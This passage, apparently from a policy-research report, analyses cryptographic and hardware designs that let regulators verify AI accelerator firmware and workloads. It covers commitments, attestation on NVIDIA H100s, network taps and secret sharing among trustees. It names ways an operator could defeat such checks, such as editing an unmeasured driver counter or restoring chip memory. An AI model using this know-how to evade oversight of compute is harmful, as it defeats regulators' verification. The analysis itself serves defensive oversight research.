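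Feng (2017), in *Trusted Computing*, describes a protocol for the Trusted Cryptography Module, China's counterpart to the TPM. The chip signs a Pedersen commitment to its configuration together with two nonces, then gives the opening value to the host, as in the 2006 design. But there seems to be no good evidence that any shipped security chip has a command for this.

A TPM 2.0 might be able to produce a salted hash without a new command. Before requesting the quote, the host could extend a spare register with a long random number and include that register in the selection. The digest would then cover both the measurements and the random number, so nobody could guess its contents. To open it, the operator would disclose the random number and the register values. If the TPM signed the quote with a key that works only in approved states, the signature would also show that the measurements have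 the reported property. This follows from the quote format and the TPM's rules for keys, but an engineer would have to test it. Because the operator's software chooses the salt, this method protects less well against false openings than one that uses a salt from the root of trust.

### Proving that a release is not on the withdrawn list

Suppose the certifier withdraws release B and two older releases. The regulator wants to know that no chip is running any of them, but making every chip open its commitment would reveal the measurements. In the 2006 protocol, the host can instead prove that the value in C differs from every entry on a list.

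For each withdrawn measurement m_j, the host and the regulator both compute G_j = C / g^(m_j) mod P. If the chip is running that release, the powers of g cancel and leave G_j = h^r. The host therefore has to show that G_j is not h^r. It can't reveal h^r itself, because anyone who had it could compute C / h^r = g^m and test the candidates one by one. Instead, it divides h^r by G_j and raises the result to a secret random power β:

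D_j = (h^r / G_j)^β mod P

If G_j equals h^r, the quotient is 1 and stays 1 whatever the power. Otherwise D_j is another number, which looks random. In the toy example, h^r leaves 13. With β = 4, the results are:

| Withdrawn value m_j | G_j | D_j | Is the chip running it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | No |
| 9 | 3 | 13 | No |
| 5 | 13 | 1 | Yes |

To stop the host from using a false r, the protocol also requires it to publish F = f^r, where f is another public number like g and h. The host then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the same r appears in C, F and every D_j.

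For 10,000 chips and three withdrawn releases, the hosts prove 30,000 inequality statements without opening any commitments. A host whose chip is running release B can't complete its proof, and the regulator learns as much from that failure as it would from an opening. The check needs only C, m and r, so it also works on a commitment from months ago if somebody kept the opening value.

The protocol as printed has a weakness because the host uses the same β for the whole list, which a regulator with two withdrawn values can exploit. In the toy example, dividing the D for 2 by the D for 6 gives 8 / 12, which is 16 modulo 23. This equals g^(2 − 6) raised to the power β, so the regulator, which knows the 2 and the 6, can work out that g^β is 12. It then looks for the m at which 12^(2 − m) is 8 modulo 23 and finds m = 5, the hidden value.

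With full-sized primes, trying 600,000 combinations of release and settings with the same calculation would take minutes per chip. A list of three withdrawn versions would therefore let the regulator identify the firmware on all 10,000 chips. Using a fresh β for every entry prevents this. With the paper's parameters, it lengthens a proof for three entries from about 1.1 to 1.5 kilobytes, for a total of 15 megabytes across the fleet.

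Publishing F also weakens the secrecy of m. No amount of computing can extract m from C alone, but F determines r, so a quantum computer could calculate r from F and then find m. In exchange, false openings become impossible if the arbiter also checks the disclosed r against F, because only one r fits F and only one m fits C with that r. This is probably a good trade for oversight.

Chen and colleagues let the verifier and the machine negotiate the list of withdrawn releases, so it doesn't have to come from the certifier. The regulator could abuse this to learn which release a chip is running. If A, B and C are the only approved releases and the regulator lists A and B, every chip that passes is running C.

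### Replacing the certifier with an agreed list

The 2008 protocol removes the certifier. The regulator and the operator agree on a list of measurements they accept as having the property, and the host proves that the hidden measurement is on the list. The chip again signs a Pedersen commitment and gives r to the host.

The host computes the same quotient G_j as before for each entry. For the entry that matches its own measurement, G_j equals h^r, and the host knows r. For the others, it would have to compute a discrete logarithm to find the exponent. The quotients can therefore serve as public keys, and the host holds the private key for exactly one of them. It makes a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds one of the private keys without showing which one. With the toy list 2, 5 and 9, the public keys are 6, 13 and 3, and the host signs with 7 because 2^7 leaves a remainder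 of 13. Chen and colleagues prove that a host with an unlisted measurement can pass only if a nonce repeats, if it forges one of the two signatures, or if it finds the logarithm that also makes false openings possible.

The signature contains one number per list entry, plus one. At the paper's 160 bits per number, a list of 300 releases adds about 6 kilobytes to a report. A list of all 600,000 combinations of release and settings would add 12 megabytes, or 120 gigabytes a day across 10,000 chips. The settings would therefore need their own commitment and shorter list. The researchers chose these sizes for the TPMs of 2008, and current standards call for longer numbers.

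Short lists endanger secrecy, because with three releases on the list, the regulator can guess correctly one time in three. Repeated queries can also reveal the release, since a chip that passes with the list A and B and then with the list B and C is running B. Chen and colleagues advise a machine's owner to refuse short lists and to guard against repeated queries with different ones. An operator with a legal duty to answer the regulator can't refuse so easily, so the rules would have to set a minimum list length.

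Doing without a certifier works when both parties can judge the software. Imamura objects that someone must still inspect the code in the listed configurations, which isn't possible when the code is proprietary. A regulator that can't read the firmware would have to delegate the judgement, and whoever accepted the task would effectively be a certifier.

### Auditing secret code inside protected hardware

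A property certificate proves that the certifier signed it, but, as Imamura points out, it doesn't prove that anyone inspected the software. His attestable audit runs the inspection inside a trusted execution environment.

The design uses two programs whose code the verifier can examine. The builder, which Imamura takes from Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the secret source code and produces a signed report that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. The auditor tests the same source, for example with static analysis or fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs), and produces a signed report that links the hash of the source to the results. The verifier checks that both reports contain the same source hash and the same hash of the build settings, and that the measurement in the builder's report equals the one that the running machine reports.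 It learns the test results without seeing the secret code.

Imamura tested the auditing part on Intel's SGX, a protected environment for single programs. The prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, scans it with the security tool Bandit, and puts a hash of the results and the script's digest into a signed report. The test covers only how the certificate is produced, not the builder or the verifier's checks, and Imamura gives no running times.

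The certificate is no more reliable than the audit. A fuzzing result means that no failure occurred during that run, so release B might have passed despite its flaw. A developer can also run many audits and show only the good ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to prescribe the tests. Imamura also cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts signing keys from current protected environments with equipment costing under a thousand dollars, and recommends that a neutral party host the audit. The risk is serious in AI oversight because the operator has physical access to its own machines.

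Attestable audit hides a program's contents but shows its measurement to the verifier, so a regulator could see which chips run the same release and when they change it. Chen and colleagues' 2006 protocol prevents this by hiding the measurement. The two ideas could be combined, although Imamura doesn't do so. The auditor would sign its result in the format the 2006 protocol requires and give it only to the operator, and the chip would hide the measurement in a commitment.

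Imamura rejects zero-knowledge proofs for the audit itself because the work of producing them grows with the computation being proved, and a fuzzing campaign is far too large. This objection doesn't apply to the much smaller proof that a certifier signed the value in a commitment.

### Attesting to what a model run did

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for attesting to operations on AI models. The prototype uses an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and a virtual machine that Intel's TDX technology isolates from the rest of the computer. For each operation, a program in the virtual machine hashes the inputs and outputs and requests a signed report of the graphics processor's state. It puts the hashes and that report into a second report, which Intel's hardware signs. For an evaluation, the hashes cover the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer,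 which converts text into numbers. A verifier can then check, without receiving the model, that the score came from that model on that test.

Training data was difficult to handle because a large dataset stays on a disk that the operator controls, and the program reads its records in random order. The researchers used a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever order the records are read in, and hashed each record together with its position so that nobody could swap records unnoticed.

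The cost depends on how much computing the operation itself needs. In these measurements, the "without" column already includes the protected virtual machine, and the program reads any dataset from disk:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B (storing it at lower precision) | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
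| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 5.9% |
| A 50-prompt chat with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
| Statistics on a large text dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt per proof | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations, but they divide the extra time by the total that includes it, which makes the percentages smaller. With a single prompt, almost all the extra time is spent hashing the 15-gigabyte model.

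They also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols for possible attacks, and confirmed that their security goals hold. The model assumes no physical attacks on the hardware, which is a large assumption if the operator is the party being overseen.

PAL\*M hides the model and the data from the verifier but, unlike a sealed commitment, reveals the state of the graphics processor, including its driver and firmware. The verifier compares that state with NVIDIA's reference values. A regulator using PAL\*M would immediately learn which chips had run release B, so the operator could not keep its firmware secret.

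The hashes of models and data in the report already work as commitments of a sort, since the operator could give the files to an arbiter, who would hash them again. But the hashes have no salt, so anyone can recognise a public model such as Llama-3.1-8B from its hash, and a verifier could find a short prompt by guessing. Adding a salt would take almost no computation compared with hashing 15 gigabytes.

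## Do today's AI chips or compute-verification proposals work this way?

No data-centre accelerator appears to report a sealed commitment today. NVIDIA's chips sign the exact hashes and send them to the verifier, with the version numbers in plain text. No published design appears to have an accelerator commit to its exact measurements and let an arbiter open them later. Several proposals make the operator commit first and disclose on demand, but they apply this to records of what the chips computed.

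### What an H100 signs

NVIDIA publishes no full specification of attestation on its H100 accelerator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from patents, presentations and experiments with the driver's kernel module, the only open-source part of the system. According to the paper, the attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block, in NVIDIA's own format, identifies the driver and the VBIOS. The chip signs the report with an attestation key, and a chain of five certificates connects this key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

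The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Then it reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the matching reference files and compares the hashes one by one. The verifier needs the versions in plain text to find the right files.

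According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, each reference file contains 48-byte SHA-384 hashes and is signed by NVIDIA. The company uses the same format for the H100's generation and the newer Blackwell chips. NVIDIA thus makes the chip, signs its firmware, certifies its keys and publishes the values that count as correct.

NVIDIA also runs a verification service, which works a little like the proxy that Poritz and colleagues proposed. But it reveals the release by passing on the driver and VBIOS versions, and it also passes on an identifier unique to the chip. In an older format, NVIDIA also lists the measured and expected values of every record that failed to match.

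The word "driver" in these reports is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes modifying the kernel driver, the software on the host computer that controls the chip, and finding that attestation still passed. A reply explains that the chip measures its VBIOS, its fuses (tiny switches that can be set only once) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

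In the running example, the chip's measurements would therefore cover a usage counter in the firmware but not one in the kernel driver. An operator could edit the driver's counter and still produce a perfect report. Covering that counter would require the computer's main processor to measure the driver, and the regulator would need a second commitment from that processor, tied to the first.

The measurements can also change without a firmware change. In one repair procedure, technicians permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by setting fuses, which alters the hardware measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the repair and report a mismatch. An arbiter who opened such a chip's commitment could find a hash that matches no reference value, even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

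### Where a commitment could go in the report

The H100 delivers its measurements through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets one piece of hardware request another's identity and condition. DMTF, an industry standards body, developed SPDM, and ISO/IEC published it as an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). The H100 may implement an older version than the current 1.4.0, so some details could differ.

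Under DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a device divides its measurements into numbered blocks. Each block has a type, such as permanent code, changeable firmware, hardware configuration or version number, and one bit shows whether the value is a hash or raw data. None of the types is a commitment. If a verifier asks for raw data that the device must keep confidential, the device returns a hash instead. This hash has no salt, so someone could test guesses at the data against it.

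The standard already includes a block in which the device reports whether anyone has switched on its debugging functions since the last restart, and whether anyone has switched on the most intrusive ones since it left the factory. A manufacturer could similarly use a bit set by the firmware to report that a usage counter is active.

A manufacturer could put a commitment into the existing format in several places:

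| Field | What DMTF allows | Use for a sealed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1 to 239 | The manufacturer chooses what each one measures | Could hold a salted hash, but only the manufacturer's documentation would distinguish it from an ordinary measurement |
| Structured manifest | A header that names whoever defines the format, followed by free data | Could hold the commitment, the boot counter and the hash of the previous record |
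| Opaque data | Up to 1,024 bytes in a format the manufacturer can define | As above, and NVIDIA already puts version identifiers here |
| Context | Eight bytes that the verifier sends and the device repeats | Too short |

A 48-byte commitment, a 48-byte hash of the previous record, an eight-byte boot counter and two eight-byte times would take 120 bytes, so space is not an obstacle. Signing is not an obstacle either, because when the verifier requests a signature, the device signs the whole exchange, including the verifier's nonce and the opaque data. One signature would therefore already cover a property and a commitment in the same response.

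Another SPDM message comes even closer. It lets a verifier challenge a device to sign a single hash of all its measurement blocks. If one of those blocks contained a fresh random number, the hash would be salted, as with the spare register in a TPM 2.0. The operator's software could keep the blocks and send the regulator only the signed hash.

NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 may already have a suitable block, though it is a network card, not an AI chip. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, by NVIDIA, lists the card's measurements. Block 50 is 92 bytes of raw data about debugging permissions, including a 32-byte nonce. NVIDIA doesn't explain there when the card generates the nonce. If it stayed the same for months, the regulator could still see when a card's firmware changed. As with the TPM, an engineer would have to test the idea.

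### What NVIDIA would have to change

Adding a commitment to the current report would achieve nothing while the report also contains the hashes. SPDM lets the operator's software request particular blocks, so the software could partly solve this by requesting only the blocks with the commitment and the property, using the regulator's nonce. The signature covers both requests and answers, so the regulator could check that the operator had asked for the agreed blocks.

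The version identifiers are harder to remove because they are in the opaque data, which the signature covers. The operator can't delete them without invalidating the signature, so NVIDIA would have to leave them out of the report or replace them with a salted hash.

The chip's certificates may also reveal its firmware. NVIDIA's verifier checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. On the ConnectX-9, the equivalent identifiers are SHA-384 hashes. If the H100's identifier is also a hash, a regulator could recognise at least part of the firmware from the certificate alone. NVIDIA would then need another way to certify keys, perhaps with a certificate that identifies the chip but not its firmware.

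The root of trust would also need new code to draw the salt, compute the commitment and check the property. Only NVIDIA could supply it, because the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It's unclear whether an update would be enough for chips already in use. According to NVIDIA's patents, one of the chip's security processors produces the attestation report, but a company presentation names a different one, and Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which is right. An ordinary firmware release might be able to change the code that builds the report if that code is loaded at each start-up, but if the code is permanent, only new chips could make commitments.

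The chain of records seems most likely to need new silicon, because the chip must keep its boot counter and latest hash while the power is off. According to the patents, the H100 can keep a security setting in a memory component attached to it. An operator with physical access could probably copy the contents of such a component and restore them later, which would erase a start-up from the record. Fuses can't be reset, but a chip that started once a day and set one fuse each time would need 1,825 of them for five years, and they would store only the counter, not the hash. A small protected memory inside the chip would be better.

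Companies that rent H100s for confidential work want to see the exact hashes to check that the cloud provider hasn't loaded vulnerable firmware. NVIDIA would therefore have to offer sealed reports as a second mode, and it has no obvious commercial reason to do so unless a regulator or a large operator asks for them.

### Committing to workloads

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a scheme for AI training in which developers commit first and disclose later. A chip's firmware occasionally records a hash of the neural network weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights. An inspector who later examines the chip can demand this information, check it against the hash and repeat part of the training. If the developer can't explain a hash, it has probably trained something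 it didn't declare.

Shavit's hashes record what a chip was computing, while a sealed measurement records which firmware it was running. The weight hashes are only as reliable as the firmware that makes them. If release B had a flaw that let the operator skip a snapshot, an inspector would need the firmware record to find out which chips were affected.

Gloria Z describes a more recent version for data centres that run finished models. The operator declares each workload in a log, for example that a server used model M on data X to produce output Y at a certain time, with hashes in place of the model and the data. An auditor picks entries at random. For each one, the operator proves that it belongs to a Merkle tree the operator committed to earlier, and repeats the computation inside a protected virtual machine.

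Such a log can be accurate but incomplete, because attestation covers one virtual machine and the operator could run another without declaring it. Gloria Z calculates that in a data centre with 10,000 processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, 1% of the capacity would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That total is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A sealed firmware record has the same limitation. It could prove that every chip ran approved firmware all year, but not what the chips worked on, unless the firmware itself keeps count of the work.

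### Recording network traffic instead of chip reports

The most detailed design of this kind is a low-trust architecture, drafted in 2026 for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. It doesn't use the chips' own reports as evidence. Instead, it records the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world, in six steps:

1. A network tap copies the traffic on the cable, hashes it and signs the hashes. The tap has fixed circuits and runs no software that anyone could hack.
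2. Only the hashes leave the data centre. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes, so it can see that the tap isn't smuggling anything out.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it bit for bit.
4. Later, the verifier picks a random subset of the hashes and sends its choice through a one-way link to an evaluation environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the operator's own facility.
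5. The operator feeds in the traffic behind those hashes. The computers check that it matches, repeat the computation and run the agreed tests on it.
6. The environment releases a result in a format that both sides have agreed on, and nothing else.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment in the evaluation environment. Each runs its own machines on the same data, and the outputs must match before a result leaves the environment. The two sides' machines should come from different suppliers so that they don't share weaknesses.

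Repeating AI computations takes fast processors, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. The architecture therefore pairs each fast processor with a small, simple device. The device gives the processor the inputs but not the claimed output, then compares the processor's result with that output. A compromised processor can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output. The comparison works only if the repeat gives exactly the same numbers as the original, so the operator has to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together.

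The hashes don't need a salt because, unlike firmware, long stretches of traffic from many users are too varied to guess. The hashes don't show what kind of data they cover, so the verifier can challenge a stretch of time but can't ask for a particular customer request. The operator can add an index listing which hashes belong to which files, and the evaluation environment can check whether the index is right. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator that wants to cheat has to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

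Random checks can cover a very large system because the number required doesn't depend on its size. If 3,000 checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the workloads break the rules. A later version might replace the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which are slow but don't require the operator to show its data to any of the verifier's machines. At the measured speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, 100 processors out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the 0.1% limit would fall to 0.028%.

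The taps would have caught part of the problem with release B. If the operator reset a chip's usage counter, the traffic record would still show the work that passed through the cable, and the regulator could compare the two. But the taps would not show which chips had run release B, unless the operator happened to install the firmware over the monitored connection. Taps are also harder to use for training, where most of the traffic passes between chips at much higher speeds, so the verifier would have to treat a whole training cluster as one unit or sample the internal traffic. The architecture doesn't address data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

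The evaluation environment could also handle sealed measurements, since it isn't limited to network traffic. An operator could enter the measurements and opening values for the disputed chips, and the environment could release only a list or a count of the chips that ran release B. The arbiter would settle the dispute without seeing the rest of the operator's firmware history. Checking a few thousand hashes takes far less computing than repeating an AI workload, so simple machines would be enough.

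### Can a regulator trust the silicon?

The low-trust architecture is based on the view that rival states should not rely on mutually trusted chips at all, mainly because nobody can prove a modern chip has no hidden function. Researchers have built a hardware backdoor by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that give a transistor its electrical behaviour. The change adds no circuits, leaves the layout the same, and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

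Another reason is that new AI hardware takes years to reach data centres, whereas the architecture is meant to use equipment that inspectors could add to existing sites in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Gloria Z also notes that proposals to build safeguards into chips face long lead times. One such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would use a separate processor inside a protected enclosure to enforce agreed rules on the accelerator.

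If this objection is right, sealed commitments won't work between rival states. A commitment stops the operator from changing a measurement after the chip has recorded it, but it can't correct a false one. A government that controlled a chipmaker could have its chips run release B but commit to release C. The signatures would all be valid, and any commitment opened in a dispute would show release C.

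A national regulator that oversees companies in its own country has to trust the chipmaker not to help the operator cheat, which is a much weaker assumption than trusting a rival state. The regulator can inspect the chipmaker, demand its records and punish it. The chipmaker would also risk its business with all its customers by hiding a backdoor for one of them. For a US regulator that oversees an American company with NVIDIA chips, this seems a reasonable basis for sealed commitments, although the operator still has physical access to its machines.

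The reply is weaker when the regulator has less power over the chipmaker. A European regulator would depend on an American company that it can't easily inspect. Google designs its own AI processors and runs them in its own data centres, so the operator and the chipmaker are the same company. A regulator would have little reason to trust a commitment from such a chip unless someone independent had examined its root of trust.

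In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote that the biggest problem with this approach is that hardware is hard to audit. Outsiders can't see how a chip was designed or made, and letting an auditor into the factory only means that everyone has to trust the auditor. The keys are a particular weakness because anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports without a chip. Gloria Z also thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on hardware vendors based in one country.

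The low-trust architecture doesn't rely on trusted accelerators, but Gloria Z recommends opening up their design. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for security chips, and some published designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. The two positions differ mainly over what an open design can prove. An open design lets outsiders check the plans for mistakes and deliberate backdoors, which would do much to reassure a national regulator. It doesn't show that the factory followed the plans, so it can't rule out the dopant attack, which happens during manufacturing.

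*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips and attached monitoring devices to whistleblower programmes. A regulator could likewise compare sealed firmware records with data from network taps. If a chip's counter showed little work in March while the taps recorded heavy traffic, the regulator would know to have that chip's March records opened first.

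## Who should hold the numbers that open a commitment?

Anyone who has both a commitment and its opening value can usually work out the measurement by trying the 600,000 possible combinations of release and settings. Neither value reveals anything without the other, since the opening value is a random number. The regulator has the commitments on file, so whoever holds the opening values would need only that file to work out the operator's firmware history.

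The operator, the chip, the manufacturer, the arbiter or a group of trustees could hold the opening numbers. For each arrangement, the table shows whether the operator can block an opening, whether anyone can open a record early or in secret, and what happens if the chip breaks.

| Who holds the opening value | Can the operator refuse or lose it? | Can anyone open early or in secret? | What if the chip breaks? |
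|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Only the operator, for its own chips | No effect |
| Chip | Yes, by disconnecting or destroying the chip | Only someone who extracts the chip's secrets | Its records stay sealed for good |
| Manufacturer | No, unless it is also the operator | Yes, the manufacturer, if it obtains the commitments | No effect |
| Arbiter, in encrypted form | No, if the operator has to prove that the encryption is correct | Yes, the arbiter or anyone who steals its key | No effect |
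| Several trustees | No, on the same condition | Only if enough of them collude | No effect |

### The operator, the chip or the manufacturer

Leaving the opening value, r, with the operator takes no extra engineering, because the chip in the 2006 protocol already gives r to the host. Storing a 32-byte value for each of the 1.8 million reports in the example takes about 58 megabytes. Nobody can then open a record without the operator's knowledge. Philippe and colleagues chose this arrangement for nuclear declarations, with North Korea as their main example. The state keeps the random numbers, so it can time each disclosure to the progress of negotiations, and a rival doesn't get a full list of targets at the start. If inspectors suspect a site, the state must show that its declaration includes the site or face a special inspection.

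An operator whose chips ran release B could refuse to open the records or claim that a disk had failed. With Pedersen commitments, the regulator can check in advance that the values still exist, because the host can prove in zero knowledge that it still knows m and r for an old commitment. If the operator had lost 1% of its values, a check of 300 random records would have about a 95% chance of detecting the loss. But an operator can pass every check and still erase everything on the day someone discovers the flaw, so the penalty for refusing must be at least as severe as the consequences of opening the records.

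If the chip keeps the opening values, the host can't delete or leak them. The chip could derive each value from a secret seed and its boot counter, and release one only when it receives a demand signed by the arbiter. But the host can't produce the proofs in the 2006 protocol without the opening value r, so the chip would have to check the property itself. Accelerators also fail, and owners scrap or sell them. If 3% of the 10,000 chips failed in a year, 300 firmware histories would be lost through nobody's fault, and the operator could easily add a few incriminating chips to the scrap.

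Manufacturers could avoid that loss by writing the seed into each chip at the factory and keeping a copy. But a thief who broke into one company could then open the records of every chip it had sold. In 2011, thieves stole seed keys from RSA, whose hardware tokens generate login codes. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) cites this theft in arguing against giving governments access to encrypted data. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents a design for chips that stop working without regular authorization, and recommends a different authorization key for each batch so that one theft doesn't compromise them all. The same precaution would help with seeds.

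An operator that uses NVIDIA's verification service already shows NVIDIA its measurements, so it would give up little more by letting NVIDIA hold the opening values. An operator that checks its own reports would give up more. If an operator makes its own chips, as Google does, letting the manufacturer hold the values leaves them with the operator.

### Encrypting the opening value to the arbiter

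The operator could instead encrypt m and r with the arbiter's public key and send the result to the regulator with each commitment. Opening a record would then take both the regulator's encrypted values and the arbiter's private key. But the regulator can't read what it receives, so a dishonest operator could send random digits and nobody would notice until a dispute, when it would be too late.

Verifiable encryption lets the sender prove that the arbiter could decrypt the message and would find the right contents. The recipient checks the proof without learning the contents. *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) describes a method that works directly on the opening of a Pedersen commitment. It builds on an encryption scheme by Pascal Paillier, which uses powers whose exponents are easy to recover. For any m smaller than n, (1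 + n)^m leaves a remainder of 1 + mn when divided by n². With n = 35 and m = 5, 36^5 leaves a remainder of 176 when divided by 1,225, and (176 − 1) / 35 recovers the 5.

The encryption hides this number behind a mask that only the arbiter can remove. In a toy version that leaves out some safeguards, the arbiter's secret key is 7 and it publishes 2^7 = 128. To encrypt m = 5, the host takes four steps:

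1. It picks a random number, say 3.
2. It computes u = 2^3 = 8, which it will send along.
3. It computes the mask 128^3, which leaves 1,177.
4. It multiplies the mask by 176, which leaves 127, and sends the pair (8, 127).

The arbiter computes 8^7, which also leaves a remainder of 1,177 when divided by 1,225, because both powers equal 2^21. It divides 127 by this mask modulo 1,225 and gets 176, which is 1 + 5 × 35, so the encrypted value is 5. The host encrypts r in the same way.

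The measurement m is an exponent in both the commitment C and the encrypted pair, so the host can show that the two match with the same kind of proof that ties C to a property certificate. The regulator then files the commitment and the encrypted values, and the arbiter can open the record even if the operator refuses and the chip no longer exists.

Camenisch and Shoup estimate that, with numbers of 160 and 1,024 bits, the regulator's check takes a little over 4,000 modular squarings for one encrypted number and roughly twice that for two. Those lengths are short by current standards, but even with longer numbers, an ordinary computer could probably check a day's 10,000 proofs in minutes. In some earlier methods, the encryption and the proof were intertwined, so the recipient had to keep the whole exchange. With Camenisch and Shoup's method, the regulator keeps only a short encrypted message,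 which helps when it has 1.8 million of them.

The operator can attach a label to the encrypted values giving, for example, the chip, the date and the grounds on which the arbiter may decrypt them. If a competitor obtained the encrypted values and submitted them to the arbiter in its own dispute to learn their contents, it would have to use a label of its own, and decryption under the wrong label reveals nothing. Camenisch and Shoup point out that several earlier schemes did not account for attacks of this kind. But the label doesn't protect against the arbiter itself, which has the key and can read the correct label.

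The arbiter can also prove facts about what it decrypts. For example, it could prove to the regulator that a particular record contains the hash of release B, or that it doesn't, without revealing which release it contains instead. These proofs take five or six times as much computation as the encryption proofs, but the arbiter needs them only in disputes. They stop the arbiter from lying about the result but not from passing the key to someone else, as Camenisch and Shoup acknowledge.

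Verifiable encryption weakens the secrecy of a Pedersen commitment, because someone with a large quantum computer could break Paillier's scheme and read every encrypted value on file. The host's proof would also take much more computation if the commitments were salted hashes. It would be simpler for the root of trust to encrypt m and r itself and sign the encrypted values together with the commitment. The regulator would then need no proof, since it already trusts the root of trust's measurements.

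### The opener in a group signature

Cryptographers separated checking a signature from identifying the signer well before anyone proposed a similar separation for firmware. In a group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, any member can sign a message on behalf of the group. Outsiders can check that some member signed but can't tell which one. An official, whom Camenisch and Shoup call the anonymity revocation manager, can identify the signer when circumstances justify it.

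The firmware case has the same structure if the approved releases are the members of the group. The regulator learns that a chip runs one of them, and only the arbiter can learn which. The mechanism is also nearly the same. A group member commits to identifying information, proves that it is correct, encrypts the opening to the revocation manager, and proves that the encryption is correct. *Verifiable Encryption and Applications to Group Signatures and Signature Sharing* (Camenisch and Damgaard, 1999) had already applied verifiable encryption to group signatures.

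In a group signature scheme, the official who admits members and the one who identifies signers can hold separate keys. Similarly, a certifier that approves firmware needn't be able to open anyone's records. The official who identifies signers should also have to prove each identification, because otherwise they could frame an innocent member. An arbiter who opens commitments should have to do the same, or they could falsely blame an operator for running release B. With a commitment, the proof can be as simple as disclosing m and r, which the operator and regulator can check for themselves.

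### Splitting the key among trustees

A single arbiter can secretly open every record, and it can lose its key. Adi Shamir's secret sharing method, published in 1979, reduces both risks. It splits a secret into shares so that, for example, any three of five trustees can recover it while any two learn nothing.

Suppose the secret is the arbiter's toy key, 7, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the curve f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x². Trustee number x receives f(x):

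| Trustee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so three trustees can calculate its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Trustees 1, 3 and 4 calculate 2 × 4 − 2 × 5 + 9 = 7. The multipliers 2, −2 and 1 depend only on which trustees take part. Two trustees know no more about the secret than an outsider, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one curve passes through both of their points.

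The trustees can decrypt without reassembling the key. To decrypt the pair (8, 127), they need 8^7. Trustees 1, 3 and 4 return 8^4, 8^5 and 8^9, and anyone can combine these, since (8^4)² × 8^9 / (8^5)² = 8^7. The toy numbers work for these three trustees, and full-sized schemes use numbers that work for any three. Because the trustees share one decryption key, they also don't need to store shares of 1.8 million separate opening values.

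How much this helps depends on how likely the trustees are to fail. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of corruption, meaning that it would help to open records in secret, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an arbiter lawfully needs it. If the trustees fail independently, three or more of the five are corrupt with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

and the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives the chance that at least three are unavailable:

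| Arrangement | Secret opening possible | Lawful opening fails |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three trustees | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| All three of three trustees | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| Any three of five trustees | 0.12% | 0.86% |

Requiring every trustee to take part gives the best protection against secret openings, but one trustee's mistake can then block a lawful opening. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, lost the result of its election because all three trustees' parts of the key were necessary and one trustee had irretrievably lost his. The election was for seven posts and the voting had taken a month, according to heise online's *WTF*. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association would hold the vote again and require only two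 of the three parts.

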